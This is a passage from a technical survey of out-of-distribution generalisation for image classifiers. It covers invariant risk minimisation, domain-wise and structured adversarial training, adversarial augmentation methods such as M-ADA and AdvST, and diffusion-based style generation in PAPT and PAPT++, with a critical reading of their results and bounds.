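$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\Big]$$

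If a model's predictions are too confident in one environment and too cautious in another, the gradients in both environments are nonzero and the penalty grows.

Their version of Colored MNIST has two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) reports that ERM scored 17.1% on the test environment and IRM scored 66.8%.

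### Where IRM fails

IRMv1 enforces much less than the original IRM constraint. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows that, for standard losses, the IRMv1 condition reduces to one equation per environment, 𝔼[oy] = 𝔼[oσ(o)], where o is the model's output and σ(o) is the probability it implies, so errors on some inputs can cancel errors on others.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a case where this does harm. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The test loss was 0.18 for true IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the relaxed version. All three make the same yes-or-no predictions, so they differ in confidence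 but not in accuracy. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

IRM can also require many environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that in a linear model IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and otherwise relies on spurious features. Photographs may have thousands of spurious dimensions. For non-linear models, they constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective but behaves like ERM on almost all inputs from a sufficiently distant environment. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adds that IRMv1 can miss the invariant predictor when each environment has too little data, even if the penalty is close to zero. Later variants of IRM address some of these failures, but *What Is Missing in IRM Training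 and Evaluation?* (2023) still describes a huge gap between the theory and the practical methods.

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from ordinary adversarial training, where each image x gets its own perturbation of length at most ε. As with Volpi and colleagues' search at a high price γ, the search for a small perturbation δ acts approximately like a penalty on the gradient ∇ₓL:

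$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\Big]\approx\mathbb E[L(x)]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big\|\nabla_xL(x)\big\|$$

Adversarial training is therefore approximately ERM plus a gradient penalty, which is also the form of IRMv1. The main difference is that adversarial training computes the length of each image's gradient and then averages the lengths, while IRMv1 averages the loss over a whole environment and then computes the gradient of that average.

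To bring the two closer together, Xin and colleagues gave all images in an environment the same perturbation δₑ. They call the method domain-wise adversarial training (DAT). The same approximation now gives

$$\max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_e[L(x+\delta_e)]\approx R^e+\varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb E_e[\nabla_xL(x)]\big\|$$

The penalty now averages the gradients across the environment before taking the length. If lightening a certain pixel raises the loss on one photograph and lowers it equally on another, the two gradients cancel and that pixel adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore reflects only changes that raise the average loss across the environment. Xin and colleagues expect these to be mostly changes to the background, since the photographs in an "on grass" environment all contain grass, while the animals differ in position and outline.

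The algorithm keeps one perturbation for each environment and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of images from environment e.
2. Change δₑ by one step of gradient ascent on the batch's loss.
3. If δₑ is longer than ε, shrink it to that length.
4. Add δₑ to every image in the batch and train the model on the result with the original labels.

With only one training environment, the method becomes universal adversarial training, which uses a single perturbation for the whole dataset.

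### How close the two penalties are

Xin and colleagues' main proposition is that the IRMv1 penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the DAT penalty. In a network with ReLU units, the output near any image x is a linear function aₓ·x + bₓ. Let y be the label (+1 or −1) and sₓ the probability the model gives to the wrong class. Then, for each environment,

$$\text{DAT: }\big\|\mathbb E[s_x\,y\,a_x]\big\|\qquad\text{IRMv1: }\big(\mathbb E[s_x\,y\,(a_x\cdot x+b_x)]\big)^2$$

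IRMv1 multiplies each image's term by the image itself and adds a bias term. This reweighting can change the penalty a lot. For example, if a model outputs 2x and the two examples are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, both have sₓ = 0.119. The DAT terms are 0.238 and −0.238, which cancel, so the penalty is zero. The IRMv1 terms are both 0.238, which gives a penalty of 0.057. A shared shift makes one class harder and the other easier, so it matters most when the classes are unevenly mixed, as in a grass environment where most images show cows.

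Xin and colleagues get a closer match when each environment is a single image, but only for the perturbation ±εx, which brightens or dims the image, and not for the worst perturbation. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, just as multiplying the output by IRMv1's dummy number does. The proposition refers to networks with any activation function, but its proof assumes a piecewise linear network. The gradient form of DAT is also a first-order approximation that holds only for small perturbations. The mathematics is therefore a good motivation for sharing a perturbation, but it doesn't show that DAT solves the IRM problem.

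### Results for domain-wise training

Xin and colleagues first tested reliance on backgrounds directly. They trained on 4,185 images in which each object stood on a background taken from another image of its own class, and tested on 4,185 images with backgrounds from random classes. ERM scored 71.9% and DAT 72.6%. The difference is about 29 images, which is roughly the standard error of a single accuracy on a test set of this size, and they give no error bars. The result is very weak evidence that DAT removes background information.

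They then used four benchmarks, each with several training environments. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST and NICO (photographs of objects in different contexts), while diversity shift dominates in PACS and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different locations). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
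| ERM | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| RSC | 58.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 43.6 |
| Per-image adversarial training | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Volpi and colleagues' augmentation | 56.3 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 41.2 |
| DAT | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

DAT does at least slightly better than ERM on all four benchmarks, which is unusual because most methods help with only one type of shift. But its gains on NICO and Terra Incognita are smaller than the error margins. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, beats DAT on every benchmark except Colored MNIST. The augmentation method of Volpi and colleagues does worse than ERM on all four, so its gains when training on MNIST alone did not carry over to these tests.

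The large gain on Colored MNIST depends on how Xin and colleagues chose among trained models. For the Colored MNIST figures in the table, they chose models by accuracy on the test environment, which a developer can't do when that environment is unknown. When they chose by accuracy on the training environments, ERM scored 52.0% and DAT 52.1%. Even when chosen by test accuracy, DAT reached only 47.5% on the environment with reversed colours, where guessing would give 50%.

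With one training environment, the gains shrink to 0.2 points on Colored MNIST, 1.2 on NICO, 0.1 on PACS and 0.8 on Terra Incognita, all within the error margins. One likely reason is that a linear classifier can cancel a fixed shift of all its inputs by adjusting its bias, and a deep network may partly do the same. After training on MNIST, the gain was larger on the USPS digits, where accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.3%, although Volpi and colleagues' search had lowered it at every setting. Accuracy on SVHN rose only from 27.8% to 28.2%.

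### When robustness to small changes is enough

Separate perturbations for each image do help with some shifts. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, proved a bound that explains when. Suppose that changing the training images by up to 2r changes the loss by at most ε on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − θ, the worst loss over all distributions within r of the true source differs from the training loss by at most

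$$\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\theta)}{n}}$$

In this version of the bound, r is the largest change to any pixel, M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of pixel values, D is the largest total difference between two images, and n is the number of training images. Unlike the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, the bound does not grow with the size of the model, and it holds regardless of how the model became robust.

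Yi and colleagues note that the theorem is useless for large r, such as the shift from photographs to cartoons, where most pixels change. For small r, the sampling term is too large. If r is 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and no two images differ by more than 100 in total, the exponent in that term is above 200,000, and no dataset is large enough to make the term small. The theorem supports the general claim that robust models perform better under small distribution shifts, but it can't certify a real image classifier.

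Their experiments fit that general claim. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, adversarial training that limited the change to each pixel raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 73.8%. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 80.2% under Gaussian noise, but fell from 67.0% to 41.0% in fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% under reduced contrast. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog and reduced contrast rescale the adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet-C, accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT with perturbations to its numerical word representations. A model trained this way on short film reviews scored 91.5% on long ones, versus 90.1% without the perturbations.

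### Structured perturbations

Independent noise is a poor model of a new environment because the images in an environment share something, such as snow, a camera or a drawing style. Searching for a separate perturbation for each image does nothing to give the images a common feature. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, found that per-image adversarial training averaged 71.2% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 71.1% for ERM. On NICO, its accuracy dropped sharply as the perturbations grew, but accuracy did not drop sharply when training used one perturbation per environment.

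They describe the difference in terms of rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build a matrix. If each image's perturbation is a row of a matrix, independent searches can make every row different, while a shared perturbation makes them all the same. Backgrounds such as grass or snow also repeat within an image, so a few patterns describe much of them. Wang and colleagues proposed two methods:

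- **MAT** learns k perturbations for each environment, with k between 5 and 20, and adds their weighted average to every image.
- **LDAT** learns one perturbation per environment and writes it as a product AB of two thin matrices, which limits its rank within the image.

MAT allows exactly the same perturbations as DAT, because a weighted average of k perturbations, each no longer than ε, is itself a perturbation no longer than ε. The choice of k therefore affects only how the search moves among them. LDAT allows only a subset of these perturbations.

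ERM averaged 72.9% accuracy across PACS, NICO and two other photographic benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for per-image training, 73.3% for LDAT and 73.9% for MAT. On Colored MNIST, MAT scored 65.4% and ERM 28.1%, but Wang and colleagues again chose models by test accuracy, and MAT's result had an error margin of 8.1 points. MAT's accuracy fell to 34.9% with 200 perturbations instead of at most 20.

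Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a linear classifier trained on cows and camels. Earlier work had shown that under ERM, the classifier's reliance on the background has a lower bound that rises as background and label become more strongly correlated. The theorem shows that with a shared perturbation, under certain conditions, this bound need not rise. That removes a reason to expect failure, but it doesn't show that the reliance is small, because a lower bound doesn't limit how large the reliance can be.

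Training with a shared perturbation also loses the original security benefit of adversarial training. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu attacked models trained with MAT and LDAT by searching for a separate perturbation for each image. Accuracy fell to 1.4% or less on PACS and the two other photographic benchmarks they tested. But earlier work they cite found that per-image training can increase reliance on spurious features.

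### Learning the environments

IRM and the multi-environment form of DAT need data already divided into environments. Splitting a dataset at random does not create different environments, because the parts follow the same distribution. Some methods infer the environments from the data, usually as a few discrete groups. *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) argues that real shifts are often gradual, as when researchers in a citation network slowly change fields. Its method therefore infers a distribution over environments and samples many environments from it.

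Matymov and colleagues do something similar with transformations of the training data. The developer supplies a family of transformations with a setting t, such as an angle of rotation, and the method learns a distribution q over settings together with the model:

$$\min_{\theta,q}\;\mathbb E_{t\sim q}[R^t(\theta)]+\eta\,P(\theta,q)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

P is a robustness penalty, such as IRMv1's, and the last term keeps q near a starting distribution q₀. Training alternates between updating q and updating the model. The objective minimises the loss over q as well as over the model, whereas an adversarial search would maximise it over q. Matymov and colleagues nevertheless describe the learned environments as challenging. Without the last term, q moved towards environments where colour predicts the label well, and accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 72.3% to 67.5%.

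That 72.3% is higher than standard IRM's 66.8% and equals IRM's result with well-chosen environments. However, a developer who can vary the link between colour and label already knows that colour is the problem. On rotated digits, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 94.2%, but IRM had trained only on rotations of 0° and 90°, while the learned distribution was nearly uniform over all the rotations in the test. Ordinary random rotation would cover the same angles. The result on Waterbirds, where bird photographs have artificially chosen land or water backgrounds, is more informative. On the worst combination of bird and background, the method reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for GroupDRO, which minimises the worst loss over known groups. With a smaller network, both scored 78.0%.

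All these methods try to remove the environment's influence, which works only if some set of features has the same relation to the label in every environment. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) drops that assumption. It lets the environment affect the label directly, models that effect, and averages over environments to make a prediction.

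## Training experiments: searching features, image transformations and generators

Volpi and colleagues let their search change any pixel but limited the changes by distance in the network's features. Later methods keep the loop of searching, storing and retraining but change what the search may alter. Some search over feature statistics, some over the strength of named operations such as rotation, and some over the settings of an image generator. This choice affects how far a fictitious environment can lie from the training data and how easily the search can make an image's label wrong.

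### Rewarding distance from the training images

Qiao and colleagues argued that the feature penalty keeps the altered images too close to the originals. Their method, M-ADA, still changes pixels and still charges for movement in feature space, but it also rewards the search for producing images unlike the training set. For a training image x with features g(x) and label y, the search uses gradient ascent to find an altered image x⁺ with a high value of

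$$L(\theta,x^+,y)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|g(x)-g(x^+)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x^+-V(x^+)\|_2^2$$

V is an autoencoder trained on the source images. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error, the last term, measures how far x⁺ has moved from the training data. The corresponding ambiguity set contains environments that lie within ρ of the source in feature space and at least η away from it in pixel space. After generating each environment, M-ADA retrains V on the new images, which should make the next environment different from the earlier ones.

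M-ADA also changes how the model learns from these images by using meta-learning. At each iteration, it takes a trial training step on the source data, measures the trial model's loss on every fictitious environment, and then updates the original parameters using both the source loss and those losses. This favours updates on source data that also reduce the loss on the fictitious environments.

After training on 10,000 MNIST digits, M-ADA averaged 59.5% accuracy on the four other digit datasets, compared with 49.3% for ERM and 54.6% for the method of Volpi and colleagues. Without the autoencoder term it averaged 55.4%, so most of the improvement over the older method came from moving the generated examples further from the training data. Without the feature penalty, which is meant to preserve the label, it still averaged 58.7%.

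That last figure is surprising if we expect an unrestrained search to produce mostly mislabelled digits. The small number of gradient steps may limit the damage to the digits. The autoencoder may also help incidentally, because it was trained on all ten digits and reconstructs a clean 8 well. The last term would therefore give little reward for turning a 3 into a clean 8, although it could give a large reward for making the 3 unreadable.

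On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, M-ADA raised accuracy from ERM's 56.1% to 65.6%. The largest gains were under noise, as with the per-image adversarial training of Yi and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 60.6% under shot noise but only from 65.9% to 69.4% in fog. Improvements were smaller on the SYNTHIA street scenes. Average overlap scores rose from 18.7 to 22.3 after training on highway scenes at dawn, from 27.2 to 29.0 after training in fog, and from 35.0 to 37.5 after training in spring. However, the fog-trained model's score on the New York-like city at night fell from 12.4 to 9.7.

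Accuracy on the digit sets peaked with three fictitious environments and fell when more were added, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to instability from too many adversarial samples. They also tested the method with a few labelled target images. Fine-tuning their MNIST-trained model on seven SVHN digits per class raised its SVHN accuracy from 36.6% to 56.3%.

### Searching for a damaging style

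In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2021), Shu, Wu and colleagues searched for damaging changes to a network's hidden features instead of its input images. The mean and standard deviation of each channel in a hidden layer carry much of an image's style, such as its colouring and contrast. Their layer, AdvBN, searches for the most damaging means and standard deviations within fixed limits, and the later layers train on the altered features.

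The search can shift or stretch a whole channel but can't rearrange the pattern within it. That pattern carries the shape of the object, so the restriction protects the label. Fine-tuning with AdvBN made ImageNet classifiers more robust to unseen styles and to image corruptions. The restriction suits changes of style much better than changes of viewpoint or scene, which rearrange the pattern.

### Searching over named transformations

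A developer who knows roughly how the data will change can use the method in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale et al., 2020). The developer specifies attributes, such as the angle of a digit or the colour of an object, and the adversary searches over their values without seeing any test data. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and rendered scenes of simple objects, the method improved robustness to geometric changes, corruptions and changes to objects. The labels stay correct only if every permitted value of every attribute preserves them, which the developer has to judge in advance.

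*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) applied the same idea to augmentations that most developers already use. It has 12 operations, including rotation, shearing, scaling, changes of contrast and colour, inversion and covering part of the image. AdvST combines up to three of them and searches over their strengths. Colour changes have three adjustable numbers, shearing and translation have two each, and the other operations have one or none. The search therefore controls at most seven numbers per image, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a 32 by 32 colour image.

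A single update for a handwritten 3 might go as follows. The slopes are invented, but the penalty weight of 100 and the step size of 0.2 come from the digit experiment.

1. Choose a combination of one, two or three operations at random. Suppose it is contrast followed by scale, with current strengths of 0.9 and 1.1, where 1 means no change.
2. Apply both operations to the original 3 and pass the result through the fixed network. Compute the loss L and the squared distance d between the features of the new image and those of the original.
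3. Propagate gradients back through the network and the image operations to find how L and d respond to each strength ω. Suppose the slopes for contrast are −1.5 for L and −0.005 for d, and those for scale are 0.4 and 0.006.
4. Update each strength by

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega+0.2\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\omega}-100\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial\omega}\right)$$

For contrast, the bracket equals −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0, so the strength falls from 0.9 to 0.7. For scale, it equals 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the strength falls from 1.1 to 1.06. Enlarging the digit 3 would raise the loss, but the penalty for moving its features outweighs that gain.

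AdvST repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times on the digits, stopping early once the loss changes by less than 0.1, and stores the final image with the label "3". It does this for every training image. To save memory, it keeps only the images from the last few searches. Some operations, such as reducing the number of colour levels, have no useful gradient, so AdvST draws their strengths at random, which makes the search partly random augmentation.

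The table compares the digit results, in per cent, for models trained on MNIST.

| Test set | ERM | Volpi and colleagues | M-ADA | AdvST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 27.8 | 35.5 | 42.6 | 67.5 |
| MNIST-M | 52.7 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 79.8 |
| SYN | 39.7 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 78.1 |
| USPS | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Average | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.5 | 80.1 |

Most of AdvST's improvement comes from searching over augmentations instead of pixels. Zheng and colleagues started from a pixel search that averaged 59.3%. Replacing it with the augmentation search raised the average to 77.0%, and adding two training terms raised it to 80.0%. One term pulls together the features of images with the same label, and the other discourages overconfident predictions. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adversarial search from the effect of the 12 operations.

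The operations reflect a lot of knowledge about the test sets. USPS digits fill more of the frame than MNIST digits, and scaling was the most important operation for USPS. Translation mattered most for SYN, but removing it improved accuracy on MNIST-M. Removing any one operation lowered the average over the four sets, so the full list suited these tests well.

AdvST also slightly raised accuracy on new images from the training environment, from 98.8% to 99.0% on MNIST and from 98.5% to 99.7% on the PACS photographs. The conflict between worst-case and ordinary accuracy that Mehrabi and colleagues derived for simple models didn't appear here, perhaps because ordinary augmentation already tends to improve accuracy on familiar data.

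With only PACS photographs for training, AdvST averaged 64.1% accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches, compared with 37.8% for the method of Volpi and colleagues. The gap was much smaller on DomainNet, which has 345 classes, where the same two methods averaged 27.1% and 24.3%. AdvST reached only 5.9% on DomainNet's quick drawings, so changing the geometry and colours of photographs evidently does little to prepare a model for such drawings.

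The feature penalty is again the only term that discourages changing an image's class, and the list of transformations includes rotation, which can turn a 6 into a 9. Yet changing the penalty's weight lowered average accuracy by at most 1.9 points on the digits and 1.5 on PACS, so the choice of transformations seems to do more than the penalty to keep the labels correct.

Zheng and colleagues present AdvST as an exact form of DRO, but their proof has a gap. It treats the distance from the source to a mixture of transformed datasets as the average of the distances to each one, but that average can be larger than the true distance. Suppose half the training points lie at 0 and half at 1. One transformation sends every point to 0 and another sends every point to 1. Both resulting datasets are far from the original, but an equal mixture of the two is identical to it. The theory also assigns each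 transformation one setting for the whole dataset, while the algorithm chooses a setting for each image. DRO therefore motivates AdvST but does not describe exactly what AdvST optimises.

### Learning the transformations from data

A generative model can use examples to learn image changes that nobody can write down as a formula, such as make-up, snow or a different hospital's staining procedure. An adversary can then search over the model's settings.

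*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) creates hard training images of faces with StyleGAN, an image generator whose internal code separates broad structure from finer details. The method keeps the part of an image's code that should determine the label, takes the rest from other images, and searches for the mixture with the highest loss. The resulting images differ in features such as skin tone and make-up. The error rate of a smile detector fell by 21%. The label stays correct only if the code separates the features that determine it from the rest. If part of the smile is stored with the finer details, the search can remove it.

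In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, also from 2020, Robey, Hassani and Pappas learned a transformation G(x, δ) that takes an image x and a setting δ and returns the same scene under different conditions, such as more snow. An adversary can search over δ as Mądry and colleagues' adversary searches over pixels. But learning G requires images that show the variation, so the method doesn't suit a developer who has only one environment and doesn't know how future ones will differ.

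A year later, in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani replaced the search with a constraint. The model must give nearly the same prediction for an image and for its transformed versions:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E[L(\theta,x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(G(x,e))\big)\big]\le\gamma\ \text{ for every environment } e$$

Here f_θ(x) is the model's prediction, G(x, e) is the image as it would look in environment e, and γ is a small tolerance. Training raises the penalty for disagreement while the constraint is violated and lowers it once the predictions agree.

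On Colored MNIST, adding the transformed images as ordinary augmentation scored more than 20 points lower than enforcing the constraint, even though both used the same transformations. A likely reason is that augmentation only minimises the average loss, which can be low even if the model gives different answers to a red 3 and a green 3. The constraint penalises that difference directly. At least when the shift reverses a correlation, robustness therefore depends on how the model is trained on the new environment as well as on the environment itself.

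*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced discrete adversarial distillation, which trains a smaller student model to match a large pretrained teacher's predictions on adversarial examples. The method computes these examples against the teacher, then passes them through VQGAN, a generator that rebuilds an image from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes. This removes much of the meaningless noise. Unlike a stored label, the teacher's prediction can change if an altered dog no longer looks like a dog, but the student also inherits the teacher's mistakes. The method improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, although part of the gain comes from the teacher's much broader training.

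### PAPT: generating new styles from text

Text-to-image models offer a much larger space to search. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by a written prompt. In *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), Xu, Cheng and colleagues used a diffusion model to build PAPT, which they first presented at a conference in 2025.

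PAPT learns prompts as lists of numbers and inserts them where words would normally go. A category prompt describes a class, such as "dog", and is fitted to the source images. A domain prompt describes a style, which need not have a name. PAPT starts with a few written styles, such as watercolour and oil painting, then adds new ones one at a time, training each to differ from the earlier ones. A second loss keeps the image close to its category prompt. "Adversarial" in PAPT's title refers to this competition between styles. PAPT selects for diversity without using the classifier to choose images, so it doesn't target the classifier's weaknesses.

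Xu and colleagues added the components one at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all choices of source environment. VLCS combines four collections of photographs that share five classes.

| Training data | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 46.6 | 62.0 |
| Plus images from the prompt "a photo of a [class]" | 58.8 | 68.3 |
| With learned categories and written styles | 66.3 | 69.1 |
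| With one learned style added | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| With several learned styles added | 72.7 | 73.4 |

Even the simplest prompt raised average accuracy on PACS a great deal, but about four-fifths of that gain came from the case where sketches were the only source. In that case, adding generated photographs raised accuracy from 27.5% to 66.9%. The test environments included photographs, so the generator was supplying something close to the missing test data.

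For methods like this, "single-source" describes only the labelled data that the developer supplies. The generator was already trained on a vast collection of captioned images, including photographs, paintings and cartoons. Using such a generator is reasonable in practice, but it makes comparisons with M-ADA or AdvST uneven. A style unknown to the developer and absent from the generator's training data would be a harder test.

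### PAPT++: adding the classifier's feedback

*PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), from the same group, brings the classifier back into the search. It uses the current classifier's loss to steer a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, towards images that are hard for that classifier to classify. The original generator stays frozen, and only small added matrices, known as LoRA parameters, are trained. The method has two modules.

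The first, class-level semantic reference learning (CSRL), produces the images that later hold the search in place. It generates candidates from the prompt "a photo of a [class]" and adjusts the generator to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ref}}=-\text{(average match to the prompt)}+\lambda_{\mathrm{div}}\,\text{(average similarity within the class)}$$

HPSv2, a model trained on human preferences, scores how well an image matches its prompt. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, measures the similarity between pairs of images. Without the DINOv2 term, the generator drifts towards a few high-scoring patterns; for eyeglasses, it mostly made front views of similar frames on blurred backgrounds. After 80 training steps, PAPT++ generates 32 reference images per class and keeps them fixed for the rest of the procedure.

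Xu and colleagues' algorithm makes the references from class names alone, although they describe the references as built from source data. The search therefore starts from the images the generator produces for "dog", for example, rather than from the dogs in the training set. Volpi and colleagues moved each training image outwards, whereas PAPT++ creates new images around the generated references, and the source data affect these new images only through the classifier.

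The second module, classifier-guided adversarial diffusion synthesis (CADS), does the search. It adjusts the generator's LoRA parameters φ to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{gen}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{den}}-\lambda_{\mathrm{risk}}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{risk}}$$

The risk term is the classifier's average loss on newly generated images, so subtracting it trains the generator to produce harder ones. To compute the denoising term, CADS adds noise to the reference images and measures the generator's error in predicting that noise. The error is high when the generator can no longer model the reference images well. This term constrains the generator as a whole but doesn't check the individual generated images that go into the training set.

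The full loop runs as follows:

1. Generate and fix the reference images.
2. Train the classifier on the source data.
3. Hold the classifier fixed and adjust the generator for 10 steps.
4. Generate 16 new images per class and label each with the class in its prompt.
5. Train the classifier for 20 epochs on the source data and the generated images, giving the two average losses equal weight.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been eight rounds.

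The formula for step 5 uses only the current round's images, but the experiments also keep those from earlier rounds. For the seven classes of PACS, eight rounds produce 896 images. On VLCS, the classifier's accuracy rose from the first round to the last in all four environments, by up to 4.1 points.

Sending gradients through all 50 denoising steps would take a lot of computation. PAPT sends them through only the last step, which can produce noisy or overly abstract images. PAPT++ starts the same way but adds another step after every 16 training updates. It needs up to 17.7 GB of graphics memory, compared with 10.5 GB for PAPT, but neither method slows down the finished classifier.

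### The risk bound and its assumptions

Xu and colleagues define an ambiguity set for each class. It contains the distributions of images that the generator can produce while keeping its denoising loss on the references below a tolerance. They then bound the loss on an unseen target environment. When the C classes are equally common, the bound for the classifier f that guides a round is

$$R_T(f)\le \widehat R_g(f)+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}+\frac{L_{\max}}{C}\sum_{k=1}^C\rho_k+\Delta_g$$

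R_T is the average loss on the target, and R̂_g is the average loss on the generated images. The search gap ε_adv is the difference between the worst loss in the ambiguity set and the loss the search found. For class k, ρ_k is the distance from the target's images to the nearest distribution in the set. L_max is the largest possible loss, and Δ_g allows for the finite number of generated images.

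The proof assumes that the loss never exceeds L_max, that the generator meets the tolerance for every class at once, and that the generated images are independent samples. It also assumes a standard form of diffusion process with fixed noise levels. The bound applies to images reconstructed from the generator's compressed code, so it does not cover any detail that the code loses.

The coverage gap ρ_k makes the bound hard to use. It is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when two distributions share no images. The distance between distributions of real and generated images may well be close to 1 even when the images look alike, and a developer without target data can't measure it. At ρ_k = 1, the bound only limits the loss to L_max plus some other terms, which already follows from the proof's assumption that the loss is at most L_max.

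An independent network had an average loss of 6.70 on the generated PACS images, so L_max must be at least 6.70 for a network like that. Even a moderate coverage gap of 0.3 would then add at least 2.01 (0.3 × 6.70) to the bound, which is more than the loss of 1.95 from guessing evenly among seven classes.

Another limitation is that the bound applies to the classifier before it trains on the new images. These images were chosen to be difficult for that classifier, so their loss should be high. Lowering that loss through training doesn't automatically bound the new classifier's target loss, because the new classifier may have different weaknesses, which would require another search to find.

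A separate theorem concerns label preservation. It shows that the denoising loss, plus a constant, limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference distribution P_A to the generated distribution P_φ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_A\,\|\,P_\varphi)\le\gamma_k\mathcal L_{\mathrm{den}}+C_k$$

This direction of the divergence mainly penalises a generator for failing to produce images like the references, and only lightly for producing extra images that look like something else. If half of the generator's output matches the references exactly and the other half shows the wrong class, the divergence is at most log 2, or about 0.69. A small denoising loss is therefore good evidence that the generator can still produce images of dogs, but it doesn't guarantee that every image labelled "dog" contains one.

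### Results, old and new

The table shows average accuracy in per cent after training on one environment. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard image classifiers with 18 and 50 layers. OfficeHome contains 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles.

| Test collection and classifier | ERM | PAPT | PAPT++ | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 49.3 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 71.9 |
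| PACS, ResNet-50 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 74.9 |
| VLCS, ResNet-18 | 59.6 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-50 | 54.5 | 62.0 | 65.4 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 75.3 |

PAPT++ also had the highest average on three benchmarks with several training environments. On Terra Incognita, it scored 55.2%, compared with 54.3% for PAPT and 46.1% for ERM. That benchmark's wildlife photographs differ in location rather than artistic style, so the result is evidence that generated variety can help with changes other than style.

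PAPT++'s lead in the PACS average depends on its result when trained on sketches, where generated photographs add a kind of image the training data clearly lacks. With ResNet-18, it scored 82.2% in that case, and no method outside the PAPT family exceeded 65.6%. When trained on art, it scored 70.0%, more than 12 points below the best method. Averaged over art, cartoons and photographs as sources, PAPT++ scored 70.5%, while the strongest competitor, ProMEA, scored 75.0%.

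The 2026 tables omit most of the older adversarial methods, including Volpi and colleagues' method, M-ADA and AdvST, but their published scores can still be compared with the new ones. With a ResNet-18 trained on PACS photographs, AdvST scored 64.1% and PAPT++ 61.1%. The two papers trained their classifiers differently, so a three-point gap isn't decisive, but they report almost the same score for another method, L2D (52.5% and 52.3%), which makes the comparison more credible. For this shift, AdvST, a 2023 method that uses 12 standard image operations, is at least competitive with a billion-parameter generator.

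M-ADA averaged 80.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C over the five severity levels. This would rank second in the 2026 table, but M-ADA used a different network, on which ERM already scored 73.8%. M-ADA gained 6.5 points over its own baseline, while PAPT++ gained 13.4 over a weaker one. The PAPT++ experiments leave out the digit sets, so this section has no later results to compare directly with AdvST's on those sets.

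### How much the adversarial search contributes

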